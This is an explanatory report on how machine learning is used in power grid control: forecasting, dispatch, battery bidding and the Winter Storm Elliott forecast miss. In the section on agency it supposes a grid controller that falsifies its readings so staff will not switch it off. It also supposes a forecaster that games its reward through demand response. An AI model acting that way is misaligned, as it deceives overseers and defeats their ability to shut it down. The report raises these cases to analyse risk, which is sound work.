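# Machine learning in electricity grid control: what deployed systems do and whether they create autonomous decision-making risks

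## How a power grid is kept in balance, and where learned models fit

Machine learning in electricity grid control means using learned models, which are software fitted to data rather than written out as rules, to help run the network between power stations and their customers. These models can forecast demand, trade the power in a battery, move car charging to a better hour or advise control room staff. Most automatic control on a grid uses fixed rules and mathematical optimisation instead of learned models, and some of the rules are older than the digital computer. The concern about autonomous decision-making is that a learned model might operate physical equipment in a way no person chose, or faster than anyone could stop it. Whether that can happen depends on where the model sits in the chain of control.

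### Frequency and balance

A system operator is the organisation that balances supply and demand on a transmission network and keeps the network's equipment within limits. Power lines store almost no energy, so at every instant power stations and batteries have to deliver what customers draw plus what the lines lose as heat.

The big rotating generators on an alternating-current network turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the supply, nominally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If a power station fails, customers go on drawing power, and the missing energy comes from the spinning rotors of the remaining generators. Those rotors slow down, and frequency falls across the whole network. If there is a surplus, the rotors speed up and frequency rises. Because the generators speed up and slow down together, the *Balancing and Frequency Control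 Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, compares an interconnected network to a single large machine. Frequency can be measured at any wall socket, and it shows whether supply matches demand.

Engineers express the energy in the rotors as H, the number of seconds for which it could replace the network's full rated output. If a fraction d of that output disappears, frequency starts to fall at a rate of f₀ × d / 2H, where f₀ is the nominal frequency. With H at 5 seconds on a 60 Hz network, losing 1 per cent of supply starts a fall of 0.06 Hz per second. North American grids typically begin cutting off customers at around half a hertz below nominal. An unchecked fall at that rate would get there in about ten seconds, which is too fast for control room staff to diagnose the fault, agree on a remedy and telephone a power station.

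When grid frequency falls, electric motors wired directly to the grid slow down and draw less power, which limits the fall before any controller acts. The inertia of spinning rotors also slows the fall, giving controllers time to respond. Solar panels and batteries, which connect through power electronics called inverters, do not provide this physical inertia, though NERC notes that they can imitate it with varying success.

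Tight frequency control is fairly recent. Brandt (1953) recalled in *Historical approach to speed and tie-line control* that until the late 1920s electricity companies gave little thought to more than approximate accuracy, and deviations of half a cycle were not unusual.

### The layers of control, from milliseconds to a day

| Layer | Time in which it acts | What it changes | Does a person approve each action? |
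|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Tens of milliseconds | Disconnect a faulty line or machine | No |
| Governors | Up to a few seconds | Raise or lower one generator's output | No |
| Under-frequency relays | Fractions of a second to seconds after a threshold | Cut off blocks of customers | No |
| Automatic generation control | New signal every few seconds, effect over minutes | Shifts the output of many generators | No |
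| Dispatch | Minutes | Sets new output levels | Varies |
| Day-ahead scheduling | Hours | Decides which power stations will run | Staff have time to review |

A protective relay measures current, voltage, frequency or impedance and sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. *Relay Protection*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, explains that engineers coordinate the settings so that only the relay closest to the fault operates and other customers keep their supply. Relays went from electromechanical devices to solid-state designs in the 1960s and 1970s and then to digital ones, but they still compare a reading with a setting. Learned models are barely used in this layer. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the IEEE's relaying committee (PSRC), lists neural networks that detect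 faults under "emerging applications".

Governors, the speed controllers on generators, come next. NERC likens them to cruise control in a car. A governor follows the rule P = u − Δf/R, where P is the generator's output, u is the level set by the system operator, Δf is the deviation of frequency from nominal and R is a constant for that machine. When frequency drops, Δf is negative and the governor raises output without needing an outside signal. NERC warns that without governors, frequency would keep falling until demand had shrunk to match the remaining supply, possibly reaching a level low enough to cause cascading outages. Texas RE's regional reliability standard, *BAL-001-TRE-3*, requires the system operator to calculate each generating unit's response as a 12-month rolling average. This measures performance regardless of what produced it, so a learned controller in a governor's place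 could face the same test.

If governors cannot hold the frequency, under-frequency relays disconnect pre-selected blocks of demand. This is probably the harshest thing automatic equipment does to electricity customers. The relays act without anyone's approval at the time, at a fixed threshold that engineers chose years earlier.

Governors stop a fall without bringing frequency back to 60 Hz. That job belongs to automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the system operator's control centre. It collects readings, typically every two to six seconds, and combines them into one number, the area control error (ACE):

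ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, that sets how much help the area must provide to its neighbours when frequency deviates from its target. The full formula also includes small corrections for meter and clock errors. NERC gives the example of an area with B = −50 that has agreed to buy 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW while frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW and the second is +5 MW, so ACE is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more even though frequency is slightly high, because it is drawing more from its neighbours than it agreed to.

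What AGC then does with the number is simple too. In the most basic version that Simpson-Porco (2020), in *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control*, sets out, the program accumulates the error over time:

τ × dη/dt = −ACE

Here η is the total correction for the area and τ is a time constant, usually between 30 and 200 seconds. The program divides η among the participating generators in fixed shares that add up to one, and keeps each generator's new target within its upper and lower limits. Real installations add routines for local conditions and staff preferences.

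AGC is deliberately much slower than the governors, because otherwise the two would start to interact. Simpson-Porco cites an earlier verdict that a quicker response is "neither possible nor desired". Speed is a common argument for using machine learning in control systems, but it has little benefit in this layer. Simpson-Porco found that, as of 2020, advanced replacements for AGC, a category much wider than learned models, were rare outside academic papers. The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the network, conventional AGC remains stable for any choice of time constants and bias settings. This was apparently the first such proof for interconnected areas, some seventy years after utilities began to rely on the method. It is reasonable to require formal guarantees for a neural network in a control loop, but the industry did not always require them for earlier methods.

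People have a larger part in the levels of control above AGC. Dispatch means telling each power station or battery how much to produce or absorb in the next few minutes. An optimiser usually computes the cheapest levels that meet forecast demand. The instructions can then go out by hand or automatically, and NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) provides for "manual or automated dispatch" from a central control system. Day-ahead scheduling settles which power stations will start up tomorrow and how much reserve, or spare capacity, to hold back for forecast errors and sudden failures. The United States has about 140 primary and backup control centres for its transmission networks, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The work in these centres is hardest when a plan breaks down. In his slide presentation *Generative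 AI for Grid Operations*, Ben Kroposki, a director at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (until recently the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), divides that work into day-ahead scheduling, dispatch during the day and emergency operation, and marks emergencies as the "greatest need for assistance".

The automation in the fast layers was developed without machine learning. *Testing of relays until the end of the 1920s*, by Schossig and Schossig, shows that engineers were already testing relays by then. AGC has run since the late 1940s, and course notes from Iowa State University describe its basic form as still in use. The AI timeline in Kroposki's slides starts only in the 1980s, with expert systems built from if-then rules. The fact that grid equipment moves without human approval is therefore not evidence of a new kind of risk, and any new risk would have to come from what learned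 models add.

### Four kinds of software

A forecasting model uses past data and present conditions to estimate a future quantity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the system operator for most of Texas, handles about 1,250 generating units. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists only two current uses of machine learning, neither of which is a controller. One is a model that forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, and the other is a tool that detects anomalies in market prices.

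An optimiser is software that finds the solution that best meets a stated objective within stated constraints. The standard example on a grid is the dispatch calculation. An optimiser doesn't have to be trained on data, and when it gives an odd answer, an engineer can usually find the constraint or input that caused it.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The resulting policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A policy for a neighbourhood network might use voltages measured along a street to set the inverters of rooftop solar panels, after training on a reward that drops whenever a voltage leaves its permitted band. Engineers express their intentions through the reward and the training conditions. Nobody can read those intentions in the finished network, as they could read an optimiser's constraints.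 ERCOT's paper suggests balancing and pricing as possible uses of reinforcement learning, but lists no current uses of it.

The last kind is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is such a model connected to other programs it can call, such as a simulator or a database of alarms. Kroposki presents a prototype, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool, designed to cope with floods of roughly a thousand alarms an hour. SCADA is the system that gathers readings from substations and sends commands to them. In the worked example, a person asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports that several substations have stopped sending measurements and offers to restart the data link. It next reports overloaded lines and offers to recalculate the power flows, then reports falling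 frequency and offers to redispatch generation. It ends each offer with a yes-or-no question.

These kinds of software often work in series. A learned forecast of demand can feed an optimiser, whose results can go to power stations automatically. The forecasting model then issues no commands itself, but an error in its forecast changes how much power the stations produce.

### Closed loop, advice and unfamiliar conditions

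For questions of autonomy, control is closed-loop when the software's output acts on equipment without a person approving each action. Control engineers also use the term for any system with feedback. An advisory tool gives a person information or a recommendation and cannot act on equipment itself. The same neural network could be used in either way, depending on what its output connects to.

So far, designers of language-model tools for control rooms have made them advisory. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) states the principle as "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI", where the operator is the certified person at the desk. The principle is sound, but it is a design choice that a later version could reverse, and Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes "automation especially in emergency condition". A yes-or-no prompt also protects the grid only as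 far as the operator has the time and information to say no, which is doubtful in an emergency with a thousand alarms an hour.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. On Kroposki's figures, winter demand in Texas typically peaked at 57 GW, with an extreme case of 67 GW, but the actual peak during the February 2021 cold spell was 69 GW. A model fitted only to ordinary Texas winters would have had no example of such a day, but would still have produced an output. Fixed rules also fail outside their design conditions, but an engineer can read a rule and work out beforehand what it will do at a temperature or frequency that has never occurred. Engineers usually have to test a neural network on many cases instead, and those cases may not include the one that matters.

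Grids are difficult for learned models because they keep changing. ERCOT argues for machine learning on the ground that traditional forecasting is no longer adequate for wind, solar power and fast-shifting demand. That may well be right, but the same changes are also a reason to distrust learned models, because they make last year's training data a poorer guide to next year's grid. Reinforcement learning has a further version of this problem, since a policy usually trains in a simulator and has to work on equipment that the simulator only approximates.

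### Five questions, and a working idea of agency

Terms such as "AI-controlled" can refer to systems ranging from a forecast based on weather data to a neural network that directly controls a battery. Five questions distinguish these cases.

1. What is learned, if anything?
2. What does the system put out: a number, a recommendation or a command?
3. What can it change without a person's approval?
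4. What limits it? The answer may be a physical limit, a constraint in an optimiser or a safety layer, which is a fixed check that blocks or corrects a controller's action before it reaches equipment.
5. Who can override it, and in how much time?

Conventional automatic generation control (AGC) has no learned components. It sends commands that move the participating generators without approval, within limits set for each generator, and control-room staff can suspend it and dispatch by hand. Judged only by whether it acts without approval, AGC is more autonomous than any language-model tool described above, yet people don't worry about its intentions.

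A system can act without approval and still have no aims of its own. An automated optimiser, learned or not, pursues an objective that people gave it, through outputs that people connected. It can do harm if the objective is badly chosen, the data are wrong, another automatic system reacts to it or an intruder takes it over. Emergent agency would be goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and that reaches beyond the assigned task. A battery controller that drains the battery too early because its price forecast was wrong has made a mistake within its task. A controller that had learned to falsify its readings so that staff would not switch it off would be a candidate for emergent agency, subject to the more formal tests that researchers have proposed. Reinforcement learning textbooks call every controller in training an "agent", even one that only adjusts a voltage, so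 the term does not imply agency in this sense.

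## Load forecasting at MISO and PJM

### What grid companies report using

Grid companies report that they have taken machine learning furthest in forecasting load, the demand that customers place on a network. NERC surveyed them in November 2024 and received 47 responses, which scored possible uses from 0 to 5. Load prediction had the highest average, at 2.83. Generating switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing switches so that crews can work on a line, averaged 1.08, and no respondent had taken it past testing. This caution makes sense because a bad switching order could put voltage on a line that people are repairing, while a bad load forecast has to pass through other software or a person before any equipment moves.

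The survey drew only 47 answers from a continent, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two averages. They are 1.75 apart, and each would have a standard error below 0.4 even if the answers varied as widely as the scale permits. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because companies already interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which would raise every score. The average of 2.83 also doesn't show how many companies run a machine-learning forecast every day and how many have never tried one.

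New York may provide a fuller and more recent count. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use they make of AI and to disclose their policies for it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* says they have 60 days to respond, and WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that they must then report twice a year. The first inventories are due in mid-November, and none seems to have become public by mid-October. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. The commission also mentioned models that predict outages and electricity use, which, like Consolidated Edison's uses, are not closed-loop control.

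The inventories may be hard to interpret. The commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition does not require the system to have learned from data, so read literally, it covers even conventional automatic generation control. The order may also miss the most important load forecast in the state, because it addresses utilities, while the forecast for New York's whole transmission network comes from a separate system operator that answers to federal regulators.

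Connecticut may conduct a similar review. Its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel have petitioned for one that would require details of each AI system and its human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Tong said his office knows that the state's utilities use AI, but that the extent is not public. System operators are more open about their forecasts, and MISO and PJM, two of the largest in the United States, illustrate how forecasting is done.

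### How the forecasts work

MISO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, runs the transmission network across much of the central United States. Since 2013 it has used linear regression to forecast load five minutes ahead and neural networks to forecast the next seven days. Both methods fit models to data, and ERCOT counts even linear regression as machine learning, although the method is much older than the term.

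Load in five minutes' time will be close to load now, plus some continuation of the present trend. A minimal regression for this purpose would be:

next load = a + b × (load now) + c × (change over the last five minutes)

Fitting the model means finding the values of a, b and c that minimize the total squared error on past data. If the fit gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.8, and load is 80,000 MW after just rising by 200 MW, the forecast is 80,160 MW. A working version would have more terms, but an engineer could still read its coefficients, just as they could read a fixed rule.

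Several days ahead, the present load is of little help, and the forecast depends mostly on the weather and the calendar. A straight line fits these badly. Load is high in cold weather because of heating, falls as the weather turns mild, and rises again with air conditioning. A neural network can fit such a curve because it adds up many small bent pieces. In its simplest form, with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on for temperature, hour, day of the week and the like, the forecast is:

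load = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ × g(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

Each term in the outer sum takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function g. Training adjusts the weights v, b and w to match the output to past load as closely as possible.

Outside the range of the training data, such as on a day colder than any in the data, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of g because the data don't show what customers will do. If g levels off, as the commonly used hyperbolic tangent does, the forecast eventually flattens too, and each further degree of cold adds less load than the one before. If g continues in a straight line, the forecast does too, at whatever slope the coldest days in the data produced.

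PJM, the system operator for an area from New Jersey to Illinois, runs several models and blends their forecasts using preset weights. PJM training slides (2023) list models driven by temperature and by other weather measures, a look-up of similar past days, and an ensemble. The slides compare how well the models suit normal days, holidays, drastic weather changes, extreme temperatures, and high humidity or wind. For example, if three models forecast 100, 104 and 98 GW and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blended forecast is 50 + 31.2 + 19.6 = 100.8 GW.

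Blending helps when the models make different mistakes. For two models whose errors are equally large and average zero, an equal blend multiplies the typical error by √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The typical error falls by 29 per cent if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by less than 3 per cent if ρ is 0.9. The errors are likely to be highly correlated during an unusual storm, because all the models use the same mistaken weather forecast and lack data on similar storms. Looking up similar days is particularly difficult in such a storm, because even the closest match on record may be very different.

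Staff can adjust the blended forecast before anyone relies on it, and PJM lists dispatcher training first among ways to reduce errors. The causes of error it lists include mistaken weather forecasts, holidays, daylight saving time changes, poor visibility of what customers are doing, and rooftop solar panels. The panels reduce the load that the network has to serve, so unexpected cloud looks to PJM like a jump in demand.

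PJM also retrains its neural networks routinely and runs backcasts. A backcast repeats an old forecast with the weather that actually occurred, which separates errors in the weather forecast from errors in the load model. If the forecast was 100 GW, the backcast gives 102 GW and the true load was 103 GW, the weather forecast accounts for 2 GW of the miss and the load model for 1 GW. Retraining the load model could reduce only the 1 GW error.

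### From the forecast to power stations and reserve

PJM schedules most power stations in a day-ahead market, where buyers bid for the power they want and stations offer to produce it. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains that this market settles on the demand in the bids, not on PJM's load forecast. PJM uses its forecast afterwards, in the Reliability Assessment and Commitment run, along with updated offers and updated reports of which stations are available. If the market has scheduled too little generation for the forecast load, PJM can commit more in this run.

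When the load forecast is too high, unneeded stations start up and somebody has to pay for them. When it is too low, the run may leave out stations that take 24 hours to start, and staff then notice the error too late to use them. Staff can still call on faster units during the day, and MISO's five-minute forecast feeds dispatch, which continuously corrects smaller errors.

Grid operators hold reserve to cover forecast errors and power station failures. On one day in December 2022, PJM forecast a peak of about 127 GW and had 9 GW of reserve available within 30 minutes, or about 7 per cent of the forecast. On a network with a forecast of 100 GW, the same proportion would give 7 GW of reserve. If load were 3 per cent above the forecast, it would use 3 GW of that reserve and leave 4 GW for power station failures, enough to cover the sudden loss of three large nuclear reactors. If load were 8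 per cent above the forecast, the network would be 1 GW short even if no power station had failed.

The model issues no commands in this sequence, but its forecast affects which power stations run. Staff can override the forecast if they suspect it is wrong, so an intruder who falsified the weather data would be relying on staff not noticing the error.

### The storm of December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM's area on Friday 23 December 2022, just before a holiday weekend. Temperatures fell by 29 degrees Fahrenheit (16 degrees Celsius) in 12 hours, exceeding PJM's previous record drop of 22 degrees in 2014. An early review by PJM (2023) gives the forecast peak for that day as 126,968 MW. The actual peak was about 136,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of PJM's final report.

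PJM revised its forecast several times as the storm approached. Slides hosted by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of power engineers, show the successive forecasts for 6 p.m. that day.

| When PJM made the forecast | Forecast for 18:00 on 23 December | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December, 05:45 | 123,499 MW | −9.32% |
| 22 December, 09:45 | 124,439 MW | −8.63% |
| 22 December, 11:45 to 23:45 | 125,821 MW | −7.62% |
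| 23 December, 05:45 to 11:45 | 125,475 MW | −7.87% |
| 23 December, 17:45 | 130,409 MW | −4.25% |

A forecast normally improves as the hour approaches. This one hardly changed for a full day, and it became slightly worse overnight as the storm arrived. The only large correction came sometime between late morning and 17:45 on the day itself, and the forecast was still about 5,800 MW too low.

PJM put the shortfall at about 8 per cent for 23 December and 9 per cent for 24 December. It explained that the historical data behind its forecasting algorithm contained nothing like that combination of a record temperature drop, a holiday and a weekend. This is a clear but subtle case of distribution shift, because it was the combination of conditions that had no precedent. The weather was extreme but within the range PJM had planned for before the winter, and total load stayed below the all-time winter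 peak of about 143,000 MW. Load is usually low just before Christmas, and a model fitted to past Decembers would lower its forecast accordingly. On 24 December 2022, however, the lowest load of the day was well above the highest load on that date in any other year of the decade.

Control room staff knew that such a rapid change in temperature made the forecast unreliable, so they had deliberately arranged far more capacity than the forecast required. Counting units that could start at short notice, PJM had 155,750 MW available on paper, almost 29,000 MW above the forecast peak. This extra capacity protected the grid against the model's error, and staff did not need to know in advance how large the error would be.

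They had not allowed for so many power stations breaking down. Forced (unplanned) outages rose from about 12,000 MW at the start of Friday to 34,500 MW around the time of the evening peak. If PJM's figure for available capacity already excluded the first 12,000 MW, another 22,500 MW failed during the day. The forecast error took about 9,000 MW more from the margin, bringing the total to 31,500 MW, which exceeded the whole margin. This rough calculation ignores exports to neighbouring networks, but it suggests that equipment failures reduced the margin by about two and a half times as much as the forecast error did.

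Some power station owners argued that the two problems were connected, since a low forecast meant that PJM gave some stations too little notice. PJM replied that "the load forecast did not make the generators perform poorly", and the figures mostly support this. A higher forecast might have led PJM to schedule about 3,000 MW more of slow-starting stations, but PJM did not count these among its 46,000 MW of forced outages. PJM called about another 7,000 MW that could not start in time for Saturday's morning peak. Earlier notice might have helped some of those stations, so the owners are partly right, although the low forecast did not cause the breakdowns.

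Bad availability data probably caused the control room more trouble than the load model did. Owners have to keep PJM informed of what their power stations can do, but PJM had little or no notice of 92 per cent of the failures. People supplied the availability data, with no learned model involved.

PJM covered the gap with emergency measures. On Friday evening it ordered power stations to exceed their normal economic output, called on reserves and demand response, and shortly before midnight asked the public to save electricity. It cut most of its exports to neighbouring networks. Staff also telephoned the operators of gas turbines that the market had not scheduled. By Saturday morning about 57,000 MW of capacity was unavailable, including stations that started late and pumped-storage plants whose reservoirs PJM had been unable to refill overnight. That afternoon PJM asked the US Department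 of Energy for an order allowing stations to run beyond their pollution limits. The department issued it at 5:30 p.m., and two stations exceeded their limits. PJM maintained supply to its customers throughout the storm, and the last emergency measures ended at 10 p.m. on Sunday.

### Forecasts that change the load

Demand response makes forecast error harder to measure. The forecast estimates the load customers would have drawn without demand response. Once demand response is called, nobody can measure that load, because the meters record only the reduced load.

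After the storm, PJM's calculation of its forecast error depended on its estimate of what load would have been without demand response. It first estimated that load on 23 December would have been about 140,000 MW and that demand response had reduced it to about 135,000 MW. It therefore said that it had under-forecast by 10 per cent. Once it had full information on how demand response had performed, it revised the error to 8 per cent, presumably because customers had cut their use by less than it first assumed. The errors in ESIG's table are consistent with this, since they imply a load of about 136,200 MW. The same Friday morning forecast was 10.4 per cent below 140,000 MW and 7.9 per cent below 136,200 MW.

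In that storm PJM called on demand response mainly because power stations were failing. On other days a high forecast can prompt the call, and the demand response then lowers load below the forecast. Suppose a network has 98 GW of capacity and a forecast of 100 GW, which would be correct without demand response. If the system operator calls for 3 GW of demand response, the meters record 97 GW and the forecast appears to have been 3 GW too high.

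A model trained on the metered figure, which the earlier demand response lowered, will tend to associate that kind of weather with 97 GW and may forecast 97 GW when the same weather returns. The system operator would then see 1 GW to spare and call for no demand response. Load would rise to 100 GW, leaving the network 2 GW short.

The usual remedy is to add the reduction back before training or comparing. The ESIG slides do this for PJM's past winter peaks, and the corrections can be large enough to change their ranking. Metered load was higher on 28 January 2014 (137,336 MW) than on 24 January (136,982 MW), but 24 January ranks higher once the slides add demand response and a smaller adjustment. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of D, which requires estimating what thousands of customers would have used if nobody had asked them to cut back. That is another load forecast,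 with its own errors. Reductions from public appeals are even harder to estimate because nobody signs up for them, so there is no list of participants to check.

Even if forecasts affect load and that load affects later forecasts, the training method gives no reason to think the model is steering the grid. The model is trained to match a fixed record of past days, so training does not reward it for issuing forecasts that influence tomorrow's load. Neither MISO's forecasts nor PJM's work like a reinforcement learning controller that is rewarded for forecast accuracy and has some influence over demand response. Such a controller could raise its reward by making load easier to predict.

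### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

PJM staff reported an error of 1.17 per cent in forecasting peak loads for November 2025 and described this as a continuing improvement, according to RTO Insider's trade news page *load forecast error*. Errors were relatively high during the storm of late January 2026, which brought some of PJM's highest loads ever. This time PJM overestimated the load, which is safer than underestimating it. If demand response or public appeals were in effect during the storm, part of the apparent overestimate may have been load that customers cut.

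The two reports are compatible because a month with a low average error can still include a day with a large one. System operators usually measure accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error, high or low, as a share of actual load. A month with 29 days at 1 per cent and one day at 9 per cent averages 1.27 per cent. That is almost the same as PJM's November figure, even though the month includes an error as large as the one on 24 December 2022. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told S&P Global that the measure was "wholly inappropriate" because the size of the misses is what matters. She is right about reliability, but the average is still a reasonable guide when the concern is the cost of running power stations on ordinary days.

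Claims for newer models, such as ERCOT's case for machine learning, need checking against the same standard. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google to move towards AI-driven forecasting. A fair test would compare a new model's forecasts with the system operator's own for the same hours, including the coldest and hottest ones, and would give the model only the weather forecasts available at the time. Testing on past data with the recorded weather is in effect a backcast, and it removes weather forecast error, one of the main sources of error that a control room faces.

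## Five-minute dispatch and the software that bids batteries

A load forecast affects how much power stations produce through the dispatch calculation, which ERCOT runs every five minutes in Texas. According to ERCOT's *Real-Time Market*, this calculation, called Security Constrained Economic Dispatch, finds the cheapest way to meet demand from the plants already running, within the limits of the plants and the transmission lines. The costs are based on the prices at which plant owners offer to produce given amounts of electricity.

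### The dispatch calculation

Leaving out reserves, the problem is to choose the outputs p₁, p₂ and so on that minimise

total cost = Σᵢ cᵢ pᵢ

subject to these constraints:

- Σᵢ pᵢ = D (supply equals demand)
- Lᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for each plant i
- Σᵢ sₖᵢ pᵢ ≤ Fₖ for each line k

Here cᵢ is the price plant i's owner has offered, D is the load, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lowest and highest outputs the plant can reach in the next five minutes. Fₖ is the maximum power that line k can carry. The shift factor sₖᵢ is the share of an extra megawatt from plant i that flows over line k. ERCOT (2011) lists inputs including shift factors, plant limits and ramp rates (how fast plants can change their output). A plant producing 300 MW that can change by 10 MW a minute has to stay between 250 and 350 MW in the next interval, even if its maximum is 800 MW.

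Suppose a city needs 700 MW. A plant in the west can produce up to 800 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and a plant in the city can produce up to 800 MW at $50. Without a line limit, the western plant supplies everything. If the line from the west can carry only 500 MW, the city plant has to supply the other 200 MW.

| | No line limit | Line limit of 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Western plant | 700 MW | 500 MW |
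| City plant | 0 MW | 200 MW |
| Total cost per hour | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Price in the west | $20 | $20 |
| Price in the city | $20 | $50 |

The price at each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. With the limit in force, an extra megawatt-hour in the city must come from the city plant. One more megawatt of line capacity would save $30 an hour, and engineers call this saving the line's shadow price.

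"Security constrained" means that the calculation accounts for failures that have not happened yet. For example, if two identical lines from the west can each carry 500 MW, the calculation limits their combined flow to 500 MW rather than 1,000 MW, because all the power would move to one line if the other failed. ERCOT's inputs include the flows that would follow such failures.

ERCOT also gives each line limit a maximum shadow price, the highest cost allowed in the calculation for respecting the limit. If the maximum in the example were $25 per megawatt-hour, the cheapest solution would overload the line, because relieving it costs $30. People set this maximum in advance, and their choice is partly a safety decision.

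ERCOT sends the resulting output levels, reserve awards and prices over a data link between control centres to the companies that schedule the plants, according to its training slides (ERCOT, 2025). ESIG says plants receive new instructions every five minutes. With about 1,250 generating units and 288 runs a day, ERCOT could issue up to 360,000 output levels daily, far too many for staff to approve one by one.

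This calculation doesn't require machine learning, although a learned model may have produced the load forecast it uses. The design is about twenty years old, since ERCOT (2006) had already specified the software's inputs, outputs and order of calculation.

### Learned shortcuts and how to check them

Researchers have tried learned models as aids to dispatch, mostly to save computing time. A real network has thousands of possible line limits, and the dispatch problem becomes much harder when it includes switching plants on and off or the full physics of alternating current. A model trained on past solutions can provide a starting point close to the answer, or predict which few limits will matter so that the optimiser can leave out the others at first. ERCOT lists neither technique among its current uses of machine learning.

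In the two-plant example, if a learned model wrongly predicts that the line limit won't matter, the optimiser leaves the limit out and schedules the western plant for 700 MW. A check of the flows then shows 700 MW on a 500 MW line, so the optimiser restores the limit and solves the problem again. The bad prediction wastes some computing time, but no plant receives the faulty schedule.

Skipping the optimiser and sending out the learned model's own schedule would be riskier. Checking the limits would catch an overload but not a schedule that costs more than necessary. For example, a schedule of 450 MW from the west and 250 MW from the city stays within every limit but costs $21,500 an hour, $1,500 more than the cheapest schedule that also does so.

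A cost check can catch that error too. The two outputs total 700 MW, so the hourly cost is $35,000 minus $30 for each megawatt from the west. The west can send at most 500 MW, so no permitted schedule costs less than $20,000. For linear problems like this one, a proof of this kind exists for every optimal schedule, and a computer can verify it quickly. The full alternating-current problem has no such general guarantee, so a learned shortcut there needs more caution.

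### How software bids a battery

Software also prepares many of the offers that go into dispatch. Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the east and south of the country, has unusually good public figures on this. Its system operator is the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Prices from here on are in Australian dollars.

An owner offers AEMO power in ten price bands. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) explains that the owner must set the ten prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before. The owner can then move volumes between bands until just before dispatch, and each change is called a rebid. AEMO accepts the cheapest offers first, and every plant it dispatches in a region receives the same price, normally that of the last offer needed.

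Tesla sells a program called Autobidder that operates its large batteries in electricity markets. According to Tesla's *Autobidder*, the program forecasts prices, load and generation, then bids and dispatches the battery to maximise its value. Tesla reports using it at more than 30 projects with over 8 GWh of storage, and says a team of machine learning and optimisation engineers oversees its performance. Tesla also sells guarantees of a minimum annual revenue, so bad forecasts can cost Tesla money as well as the owner.

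The Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia was an early user of the program. According to Tesla, as quoted by Electrek (2020), owners configure the strategy to suit their business aims and appetite for risk. A person therefore sets the objective, and the program chooses the individual bids.

Tesla's public description does not give the formulas, but a minimal version of the problem is easy to write. For each five-minute interval t, the software chooses a charging rate gₜ and a discharging rate dₜ in megawatts to maximise

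forecast revenue = Σₜ πₜ (dₜ − gₜ) / 12

where πₜ is the forecast price and the 12 converts five-minute megawatts to megawatt-hours. The stored energy e follows

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + (η gₜ − dₜ) / 12

where η is the fraction of the charging energy that the battery can later deliver. Both rates have to stay within the battery's power limit, and e has to stay between zero and its capacity.

The value of holding stored energy depends on the price forecast. For example, a battery with a power limit of 150 MW might hold 150 MWh. At 5 p.m. the price is $150/MWh, but the forecast for the hour from 6 p.m. is $300/MWh. The software bids the battery's 150 MW in a $300 band, so AEMO doesn't dispatch it yet. A few minutes later the wind picks up and the forecast for 6 p.m. drops to $100/MWh. The software moves the volume to a $100 band, AEMO dispatches the battery in its next run, and the owner receives $150/MWh.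 If the software had kept to the old forecast and the price had then fallen to $100/MWh, the owner would have earned $7,500 less.

Batteries can also earn money by standing ready to correct the grid's frequency. The software has to divide the battery's capacity between these frequency services and the energy market. A price change in one can alter the best offer in the other, which causes much of the rebidding.

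Fluence's Mosaic, a rival to Autobidder, has a similar structure. It uses machine learning on thousands of variables to forecast prices, then calculates the best bids for periods from the next interval to the next day, according to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules. As in load forecasting, the machine learning produces a forecast, but here the result can change what equipment does without a person approving it.

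### What limits the software

Physical limits are the simplest. Hornsdale can deliver 150 MW and store 194 MWh, according to Open Electricity's *Hornsdale Power Reserve*, so no bid can get more than about 1.3 hours of full power from a full charge. Bids also pass through AEMO's dispatch calculation, which won't schedule a battery in a way that is predicted to overload a line if another feasible schedule exists.

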